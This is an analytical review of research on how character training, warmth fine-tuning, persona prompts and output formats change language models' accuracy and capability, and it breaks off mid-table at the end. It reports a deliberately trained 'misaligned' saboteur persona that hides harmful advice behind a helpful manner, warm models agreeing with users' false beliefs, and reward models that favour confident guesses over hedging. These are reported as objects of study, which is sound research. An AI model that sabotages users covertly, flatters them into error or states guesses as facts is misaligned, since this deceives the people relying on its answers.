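Companies that train a character into an assistant rarely publish their full method or the model's ability scores before and after training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published both for three small open models, and they conclude that their training has "little to no effect" on general capabilities. Because they changed the models' weights, their experiment is relevant to the weak form of the claim as well as the strong one.

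### Training eleven characters

The three models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all already trained as chat assistants. The eleven personas were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, flourishing and misaligned. The flourishing persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, and the misaligned persona is a saboteur that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner. For each persona, the researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. In the humorous one, for example, the speaker is not afraid to tease people gently.

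Training began with preference data. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of requests in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same requests without the constitution. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the in-character answers to its own. The training examples left out the constitution, so the small model learned to behave this way without being told to.

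Next, the small model wrote its own training text. It produced 10,000 responses to ten requests for self-reflection, such as writing its own biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on these 12,000 transcripts to teach it details of the character that ten statements could not cover. In one sample, the humorous Llama wrote a conventional haiku about snowflakes after the preference training, and one comparing its thoughts to popcorn after training on its own text.

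### Checking that the character changed

Models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour poorly, so Maiya and colleagues looked at which traits a model shows when it has a choice. They name two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", in a system prompt and tell the model to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then replies to a real user's request, and a judge decides which trait the reply shows, which makes that trait the winner of the comparison.

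The researchers calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, from 25,000 of these rounds. Each trait took part in about 330 rounds. On the standard Elo scale, a trait rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the rounds between them.

Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. After training on the loving persona, the correlation rose to 0.87. The scores also spread out, so the models chose some traits much more consistently than before. Training also suppressed traits, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. For example, both the loving and flourishing personas made models less likely to choose arrogance.

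GLM 4.5 Air wrote the in-character answers for all three models and also judged the rounds. The models may therefore have converged partly on GLM's portrayal of a loving assistant, and a judge from another developer might find less agreement. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make their tests circular, and suggest adding human raters and other judges.

They also tested how easily a model drops its persona. They gave models 500 requests, each followed by an instruction such as to stop role-playing or reply in a neutral style, and trained a classifier to identify the persona from the reply. Personas from a system prompt often disappeared. Those from activation steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas were the most robust on average.

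In a related test, the original model answered a request in its usual style, and the trained model wrote the next reply when the user asked for more. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen at identifying the persona in the second reply. With preference training alone, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

This robustness makes the weak form of the claim harder to test. A tester trying to measure a remorseful model's best performance might tell it to stop apologising and answer plainly, but the training makes the model less responsive to such instructions. A developer can still recover the original model by removing the low-rank adapters.

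A judge also compared pairs of replies and picked the more coherent one. The researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. These are the shares of comparisons that the fully trained models won:

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
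| Preference training alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's 56.5% has a standard error of 6.2 points, so a system prompt may have worked just as well for that model. Steering sometimes failed badly. When a user suggested that vaccines exist to make money for doctors, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic replied partly in capitals and then produced a long string of hyphenated words, while the trained version made a recognisable joke about the user's research. GLM 4.5 Air was again the judge.

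### What happened to the benchmark scores

Maiya and colleagues tested ability only in the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas, using five multiple-choice benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. ARC Challenge covers school science, and MMLU covers broad knowledge. The table shows each original model's score in per cent and the change after training in percentage points.

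| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, original** | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| **Qwen, original** | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
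| Loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
| **Gemma, original** | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

For the flourishing and loving personas, 24 of the 30 scores changed by less than 3.5 points. However, all ten of Llama's scores fell. Most of these drops are small enough that each could be due to chance, but together they suggest a slight loss of ability.

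Qwen's gain of more than ten points on WinoGrande probably has little to do with character, since the saboteur gained 7.7 points too. The original Qwen scored only 59.5% on a test where random guessing scores 50%, so something about the test's format may have held it back, and further training of any kind may have helped. Gemma's scores on HellaSwag also rose for all three personas.

Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss. Its score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one, and each drop is about four times the standard error of the difference. These figures do not fit the claim by Maiya and colleagues that the only notable reductions came from the misaligned persona. A drop on a test of truthfulness is especially awkward for the flourishing persona, which was supposed to be candid. Maiya and colleagues did not train a neutral control,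 so the drop could come from the personas or from the extra training.

The misaligned persona lost the most, partly because the researchers trained it to mislead. Its constitution describes giving plausible but misleading information, and many of its training examples contained subtly wrong answers. Qwen lost 19.1 points on TruthfulQA but only 0.6 on MMLU, which suggests that it kept most of its knowledge. Llama lost 13.5 points on MMLU, and the table doesn't show whether it lost knowledge or learned to choose wrong answers. Briefly retraining Llama on honest answers, as in the biography experiments, would help show which happened.

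The scoring method also limits what "little to no effect" can mean. A program compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers and counted the most probable one as its choice, so the models never wrote answers. A persona that makes a model ramble, apologise or jump to conclusions could hardly lower such a score.

The remorseful, impulsive and sycophantic personas seem more likely to interfere with real work than the loving one, but the researchers did not run the benchmarks on them. In one sample exchange, a user asked how familiar the model was with differential geometry. The original Llama gave an organised list of topics. After preference training, the impulsive version wrongly called the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, the "holy grail" of the subject. One reply is weak evidence, but a multiple-choice test could not have caught this mistake.

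The MMLU scores are also imprecise, with standard errors of 3.1 to 3.6 points. If the two versions had answered separate samples of questions, their scores would need to differ by about nine points to make chance an unlikely explanation. But they answered the same questions, so comparing the answers one by one could detect smaller changes. The results are good evidence that a friendly persona need not cause a large loss of knowledge in a small model. They are almost no evidence about programming, long answers or work with tools, which Maiya and colleagues say a deeper study should include.

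The five benchmarks also don't measure refusals. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow response format can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests that ask for the same format.

### Personas assigned by a prompt

Researchers have tested many more personas with prompts than with fine-tuning, because adding a persona to a prompt takes a sentence rather than a training run. Most of these studies assign the model an occupation or an area of expertise, so they provide more evidence about roles than about tone.

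*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on four families of open models using 2,410 MMLU questions. No role performed significantly better overall than using no role, and some performed worse. Two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, were insensitive to all 162 roles. "You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer", which suggests that the model's assumed expertise was not the most important factor.

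Choosing the best of 162 roles for each question in hindsight raised accuracy a great deal. However, attempts to predict the best role in advance often did no better than picking at random. The gain is therefore of little use in practice to someone who cannot tell which of the 162 answers is right.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for expert roles, based on tests of nine open models on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The role improved performance or made no significant difference on 78–100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best with moderately specific experts, such as an expert in ancient history for a history question. It improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. But with very narrow experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved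 on.

Giving a model a name or a favourite colour sometimes lowered its accuracy, though neither should matter. The researchers recorded the worst result among twelve names or six colours, and in the most extreme case accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Picking the worst of twelve results makes some drop likely even if names have no effect, but not one that large. A regression that covered all the names and colours also found an average drop.

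They also told each model that it had a particular level of education. On 51–88% of tasks, the largest Llama and Gemma models tended to score higher as the stated level rose. This fits the theory that a model matches the accuracy of the kind of person its prompt suggests.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that an expert persona could lower accuracy even when the expertise was relevant. In the main comparison on MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. When asked for the chance that two dice total at least 3, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but as a mathematics expert it began by adding 3 and 6 to get "9 outcomes".

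Expert personas helped with some other tasks. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores written replies from 1 to 10, long persona descriptions raised scores in five of eight categories. The score for extracting information from text rose by 0.65 points, while the coding score fell by the same amount. Some of the gains may reflect the judge's preferences, since Hu and colleagues say the science and technology persona added no knowledge but gave replies a structure closer to what the judge expected.

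Models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 scored higher on reasoning, coding and science with every persona, whether or not the persona's expertise was relevant. Hu and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt simply triggered more reasoning. If so, an equally long prompt without a persona should produce much the same gain.

Prompt length may also explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Zheng and colleagues mostly found no effect with prompts of a few words, while the largest loss on MMLU came from a long description. Results also depend on the test. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles consistently added depth but made answers less clear. Expert roles raised average scores in medicine and psychology, where people may value a professional's caution, and lowered them in finance, law, science and technology. The changes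 were small. In medicine, for example, the average rose from 4.394 to 4.457.

*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes the effects of personas on accuracy as "not reliably beneficial", and they are not reliably harmful either. A developer who wants an assistant to sound like a doctor should test the specific prompt on the specific model, because neither the average effect nor the plausibility of the role predicts the result well.

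A small change in wording can greatly change a model's accuracy on individual questions while leaving its average score about the same. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each, beginning the prompt with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". GPT-4o's overall scores with the two wordings were statistically indistinguishable. Its accuracy on single questions differed by as much as 63 percentage points, and each wording did better on some questions. These experiments varied the user's manner rather than the model's, and neither model reasons at length before it answers.

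### Output formats and short answers

Meincke and colleagues also removed an instruction telling the models to write "The correct answer is" before their choice. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on all 100 attempts then fell by 8.6 percentage points. The share it answered correctly on most attempts fell by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The instruction therefore made GPT-4o more consistent without noticeably changing how many questions it could usually answer.

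Stricter formats tend to have the opposite effect. Programs often need a model's answer in JSON, a format that puts each piece of information in a labelled field. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that strict formats lowered performance on reasoning tasks by 10–30%. A model can lose accuracy if it has to fill in the answer field before working out the answer.

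Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested whether this still happens. They asked ten models to answer competition mathematics problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. In the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points on average. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better with a format than without one.

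Software can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break its rules. Most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for the format, although many researchers had attributed it to this blocking. One exception was GPT-5.4 nano, whose mathematics score fell 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML and 59.4 points when software enforced it.

Qwen3 32B's score for prose quality also fell, from 56.7% to 49.9%, when it had to write in LaTeX. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging did not restore the score, so the commands alone did not explain the drop. When the model first wrote freely and then converted its text to LaTeX, it lost only 0.5 points.

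*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that formats hurt models that are already near the limit of what they can do. The experiments compared three prompts on 100 hard mathematics problems. The first asked only for step-by-step reasoning. The second asked for JSON with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. The third asked for the same information without any special format, to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of a longer, more demanding prompt.

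| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's drop of 36 points seems to contradict *The Format Tax*, where the same model lost nothing on mathematics. Fan's JSON prompt required so much text that many of Haiku's replies hit the token limit before they were complete, which probably explains the difference. But GPT-4o mini's loss remained when it had four times as many tokens and finished every reply, so the token limit does not explain all of the losses.

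The idea of spare capacity is also hard to test. Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same with the step-by-step prompt, so that score did not show which of them would do worse with JSON. If the only sign that a model lacks spare capacity is that it scores worse with JSON, the explanation predicts very little. Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on harder problems from the AIME competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133, which is weak evidence that the format can lower stronger models' scores too.

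Other researchers doubt that format has much effect. Fan reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. This finding fits Fan's results on school arithmetic, where none of the changes was statistically significant. A developer who tests a format only on easy problems could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

Fan and Lee's team each found that models recover most of the lost accuracy if they reason first and format the answer afterwards. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it had to do both at once. The models could still solve the problems, but the format had kept them from reasoning as they usually do.

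These experiments varied format rather than length, but they also suggest what an instruction to be brief might do. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer through a function call, the model filled in the required fields without writing out any reasoning. Its typical reply shrank from 752 tokens to 328, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. A model that does all its reasoning in the visible reply could lose accuracy in the same way if a prompt limits it to one sentence. A model that reasons privately first should lose less, as long as the limit applies only to the final answer. Claude Code's brevity instruction, which also limited the text between tool calls, shows that some loss is possible even in a recent model.

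## Experiments on training models to be warm

Maiya and colleagues' loving persona barely changed most of the small models' scores on multiple-choice tests, which don't require written answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had models answer in their own words and found that the warm versions made more mistakes. Their *Nature* paper is the published version of the 2025 preprint discussed under measurement. In October 2026 another team replied that much of the increase in mistakes came from the training data rather than from warmth.

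### How the models became warm

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations, divided equally among factual, creative, technical and advice requests, refusals, and a category for everything else. They balanced the sample to keep the models from associating warmth with one kind of task or losing the ability to refuse. They then had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 responses in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve meaning and factual accuracy, and checked 50 of the rewrites.

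The researchers fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

The rewriting prompt in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint instructed GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. This goes beyond a friendly tone, and a model that learns to validate feelings might go on to validate claims. The experiment therefore tests one kind of warmth, and a model trained to disagree cheerfully might have done better.

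The warm and original models answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical questions so that a patient became, for example, the user's brother. GPT-4o marked the answers.

### How many more mistakes

The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that accounts for differences between tasks and models.

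Ibrahim and colleagues also added remarks about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or reasons for asking. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

When the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. Much of that gap is the general loss of accuracy, since in the preprint's regression the gap was 7.6 points even without a false belief. Only the other 3.4 points or so came from warm models being more easily swayed.

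The averages also hide large differences between models. The preprint gives these gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
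| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness more than doubled the gap for Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral Small and GPT-4o.

The abstract gives the increase as "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The article doesn't define the range, but it seems to describe the worse cases. Across all the combinations of model and message in the preprint, the gaps run from 0.25 to 27.5 points. Only about a third reach 10, and nearly all of those come from Mistral Small and Qwen.

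In its press release, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, said that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is different from 10 to 30 percentage points more. If a model gets 20% of answers wrong, 10 per cent more mistakes would bring it to 22%, while 10 percentage points more would bring it to 30%. Mistakes rose by 60.3% on average relative to each task's starting error rate, so the press release understates the typical effect. The abstract overstates it.

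### What the controls rule out

MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed for most models. Ibrahim and colleagues report one exception, Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. In the preprint, GPT-4o's MMLU score also fell, from 84.3% to 82.2%, more than its margin of error.

The drops in MMLU scores do not match the drops in accuracy in conversation. Mistral Small scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after training, yet its error rate on plain questions rose by 15 points. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop on MMLU, but its error rate on plain questions barely rose. A general loss of capability is therefore a poor explanation for the extra mistakes, although MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has retained the particular facts tested in TriviaQA.

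On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, each warm model's refusal rate differed from its original's by less than two points. This suggests that weaker safeguards don't explain why warm models repeated conspiracy theories.

However, the warm Llama models refused far fewer medical questions than the originals. In the preprint's counts, the original Llama 3.1 70B declined 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version declined 50. For Llama 3.1 8B, refusals fell from 708 to 56. The researchers excluded most refusals from scoring, so the warm versions were scored on some questions that the originals had declined, perhaps because those questions were harder. Even if all the extra answers were wrong, they would add only about one percentage point to either model's average error rate across the four tasks.

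Response length explains little too, as the earlier discussion of measurement found.

The most important control is the cold training, which Ibrahim and colleagues ran for the published version. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, emotionally neutral responses. The cold copies' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm copies in 79% of comparisons. If the conversations or fine-tuning itself had caused the warm copies' mistakes, the cold copies should have made them too.

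Warm and cold training were not perfectly matched. Cold training of GPT-4o was unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments to the weights. The original models' writing may also have been closer to the cold responses than to the warm ones, which would have left cold training with less to change.

Finally, they put the warmth instructions in a system prompt without changing the weights. Accuracy still fell in some cases, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. In the preprint, Qwen's accuracy fell by about 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama 3.1 70B gained about 4 points on plain questions but lost almost 4 when the user was sad and had a false belief. So, at least in Qwen, warmth can lower accuracy without erasing anything from the model.

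### The case for a neutral baseline

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that these experiments lack a neutral model trained on the same conversations. The ShareGPT training data consists of long, varied chats, whereas the tests consist of single factual questions. Training on one kind of text can make a model worse at another regardless of tone, a problem known as *distribution shift*.

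They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original responses, one made them all warm, and an "adaptive" one matched the tone to the request, for example direct for mathematics and warm for personal problems. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a small reasoning model from DeepSeek on each. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after training on the neutral and warm versions:

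| Model and training | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, neutral | −2 | −9 | −2 | −14 |
| Llama, warm | −6 | −9 | −3 | +2 |
| Qwen, neutral | −5 | −9 | −3 | +1 |
| Qwen, warm | −9 | −6 | −4 | −3 |
| DeepSeek, neutral | −14 | −3 | −10 | −27 |
| DeepSeek, warm | −5 | −2 | −9 | −23 |

On the three question sets that both teams used, the neutral versions lost an average of 6.3 points and the warm versions lost 5.9. This is strong evidence that warmth experiments need the neutral control described earlier.

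Shi and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about the losses in the *Nature* study, because the two teams used different tests. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and scored TriviaQA answers by exact match. Ibrahim and colleagues found the losses in free conversation, and Shi and colleagues' tests would mostly miss a problem that appears only there.

The neutral version also has a confound, because its responses are ChatGPT's originals from a dataset released in 2023, while a newer model rewrote the others and may have improved them. Training a 2025 model to imitate an older one could make it worse regardless of tone. The DeepSeek model may have lost 27 points in mathematics partly because training on ordinary chats taught it to skip the long reasoning it relied on.

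### Whether the cold versions already answer the objection

Shi and colleagues cite the 2025 preprint, which included cold copies of two models, but don't discuss those copies in their main text. The cold copies largely serve as a neutral baseline, because they were trained on the same conversations and with the same settings as the warm copies, and did not get worse overall.

A cold style can itself affect a model's score, though. If training on ShareGPT lowered the score by 7 points and terseness raised it by 7, the cold copy would match the original, and a loss caused by the data would be wrongly attributed to warmth. This could have happened by coincidence in one model, but the cold copies of both Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their originals, so the two effects would have had to cancel out twice. Distribution shift is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap for these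 models.

The objection is harder to dismiss for Mistral Small, which had the largest gap on plain questions, and for Llama 3.1 8B, because neither had a cold copy. Fine-tuning may also damage small models more easily. All three models in the reply's fine-tuning experiments had about 8 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues trained them on about ten times as many conversations at twice the learning rate. Both teams could be right about their own models. Heavy training on old chats may damage small models whatever the tone, while lighter training for warmth may make larger ones less accurate in conversation.

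Testing a neutral copy of each of the original five models in free text would resolve most of this uncertainty. GPT-4o should rewrite the neutral responses too, without changing their tone, so that the procedure matches the one used for the warm copies.

### Warmth from matched data, prompts and rewards

Shi and colleagues then trained the same three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, many of them from the tests' own training sets. The warm versions' scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA changed by no more than 3 points. The researchers conclude that most of the earlier loss came from training on data that didn't match the tests. But practice on similar questions could also have offset a loss caused by warmth, and this time they trained no neutral version to check.

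Scores on one test, MASK, still fell in all three warm models, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. MASK tests honesty by asking a model what it believes and then checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure, for instance when a user wants an article claiming that the Moon landings were faked. In the ShareGPT experiment, however, the warm versions had scored higher than the neutral ones, so the effect of warmth on this test is unclear. The scores are also imprecise because the test has only 125 items.

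In their sycophancy test, the model gives its opinion on questions about philosophy, language research and politics after the user has given theirs. The original Llama already sided with the user 96.3% of the time, so the test could hardly have detected an increase in sycophancy.

The reply's experiments with system prompts fit its title least well. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with a version of the first study's warmth prompt than with a prompt that asked for concise answers without emotional language. Its score fell from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA, from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA, and from 43.4% to 21.7% on a test of medical reasoning. These experiments involved no training, so distribution shift cannot be the cause of these drops.

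The same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, so it changed more than the tone. Its detailed instructions may have helped the model organise its answer. The pattern was different for GPT-4o mini, which lost 11 points on TriviaQA and only 2 on MedQA. Some of the TriviaQA loss may come from the exact-match marking, which rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

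The reinforcement learning experiment was a single run on Qwen 2.5 7B. A model judge rewarded empathetic responses, with smaller reward terms for length and general quality. The empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points and the MedQA score rose by 2. Shi and colleagues call this result preliminary. The experiment also had no comparison run with a different reward, the kind of control they found missing in the earlier study.

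### Facts inside emotional messages

Shi and colleagues built EmoFact to test whether feelings in the user's message affect accuracy. They took 1,664 questions from ten benchmarks and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each one, which gave 13,312 prompts. They ran these on the original Llama and DeepSeek models and on the warm and adaptive versions trained on matched data.

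Adding emotional remarks did not consistently hurt the warm models more than the originals. On TriviaQA, the original Llama lost 4 points and the warm one lost 5. On medical reasoning, the original fell from 43% to 29%, while the warm version fell only from 53% to 49%. The original sometimes directed users to crisis support instead of answering. This is arguably sensible, since some of the added remarks describe despair, but it counts as a wrong answer on the test.

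The original Llama scored 42% on medical reasoning when the emotional remark came before the question and 17% when it came after. MASK scores were higher with emotion than without it in all six versions.

These results weaken the idea that warm models are generally more vulnerable to emotional users. They do not directly contradict the 11.9-point gap for sadness, because the warm models were trained differently and most of the tests did not involve open conversation. The first study's figures also varied widely across models, and sadness narrowed the gap for two of the five.

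### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

The simplest method is to tell the model which goal comes first. Shi and colleagues tried a prompt that puts accuracy above tone and says that warmth must never lead the model to agree with wrong claims. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.9% on TruthfulQA and 58.6% on MedQA, both better than with the concise prompt. But its empathy score rose only from 3.47 to 3.78, compared with 4.67 for the full warmth prompt, so the prompt did not remove the trade-off between warmth and accuracy.

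Adaptive training has a similar limit. On the matched data, it raised the share of opinion questions on which Llama did not side with the user from 3.7% to 9.6%, while uniform warm training left it unchanged. But uniform warm training produced the highest empathy score in 17 of 18 comparisons across models and evaluators. Adaptive training also requires someone to decide which tone each request needs. The researchers assigned tones by dataset, which would not work for a frightened user with a medical question, who needs both sympathy and precision.

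Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but they tested neither. In the tilting formula, a reward for warmth alone can give a kind correction and a kind falsehood the same score. Adding a reward for accuracy would give the correction a higher score. The empathy reward in the reinforcement learning run included a judge's opinion of accuracy, but nothing checked that opinion against the right answers.

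Anthropic's method of adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning might help as well. A developer could add the sycophancy vector while training on warm responses and remove it afterwards, so the model learns the warm tone with less of the sycophancy. This would work only if warmth and sycophancy have sufficiently different directions in the model's activations.

### Lost facts or unused ones

A warm model that gives a wrong answer may have lost the fact, which would be a loss of capability. It may also still have the fact but agree with the user anyway, which would be a change in default performance.

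Several results suggest that models trained to be warm keep most of their factual knowledge. MMLU scores held steady in most models, and a warm system prompt caused some of the same mistakes without changing the weights. In one of the preprint's examples, warm GPT-4o was asked for the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part. It named the Second World War but still had the fact that ruled out this answer, since it added that the United States had played a significant role in that war.

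However, agreement explains only part of the problem. Most of the rise in errors also appeared when the user stated no belief for the model to agree with. A warm model might retain a fact but fail to use it because it starts with sympathy and an anecdote instead of working through the question. Its opening could affect its accuracy, as the word "Alright" did in the mathematics experiment.

A researcher could tell these explanations apart by asking the warm and original models the same questions several times in three ways: with the user stating a false belief, without one, and without one but with an instruction to answer plainly and carefully. If the warm model is wrong only when the user states a false belief, it is agreeing with the user. If the instruction restores the right answers, the warm style was causing the errors.

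The researcher could take the questions that the warm model still gets wrong, briefly retrain both models on plain-toned answers to half of them, and test both on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did with invented biographies. Suppose the original model could answer all of these questions correctly. If the retrained warm model gets 95% of the untrained half right, it had kept nearly all the facts. If it gets 40%, many are probably gone.

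## Experiments on flagging uncertainty instead of answering fluently

A model trained to be warm may go along with a user's false belief. A model can also mislead a user who has said nothing false, by stating a guess as if it were a fact. Developers can train a model to say how sure it is, or to *abstain*, which means declining to answer when it isn't sure enough. Experiments on abstention can test whether capability stays the same when style changes, because researchers can tell the trained model to answer every question and count how many it still gets right.

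### Why ordinary training favours confident answers

Pre-training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, and the model tends to fill them with plausible text. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

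Post-training could teach a model to admit gaps in its knowledge, but most benchmarks give higher scores for guessing than for abstaining. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40 questions, it scores 60 with no mistakes. Guessing on them raises its average score to 64 but adds an average of 36 mistakes.

Of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives partial credit for "I don't know", and its scoring guide may still rank that response below a fair answer containing invented facts. They therefore want to change how popular benchmarks are scored. They think adding a few tests for made-up facts would have little influence against hundreds that reward guessing.

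This argument is about developers' incentives, but there is more direct evidence that preference training discourages hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82. Hedged statements received negative scores, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). In the human ratings, emphatic phrases were slightly more common in the responses that people rejected, so raters seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty.

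People may have rejected some hedged responses because they were worse in other ways. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the right answer contained a hedge, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A language model trained on these scores could learn to stop hedging even when a hedge is warranted.

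### Similar accuracy, very different errors

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions on which models may decline to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says the ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible while making few mistakes. Kalai and colleagues use it to compare two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
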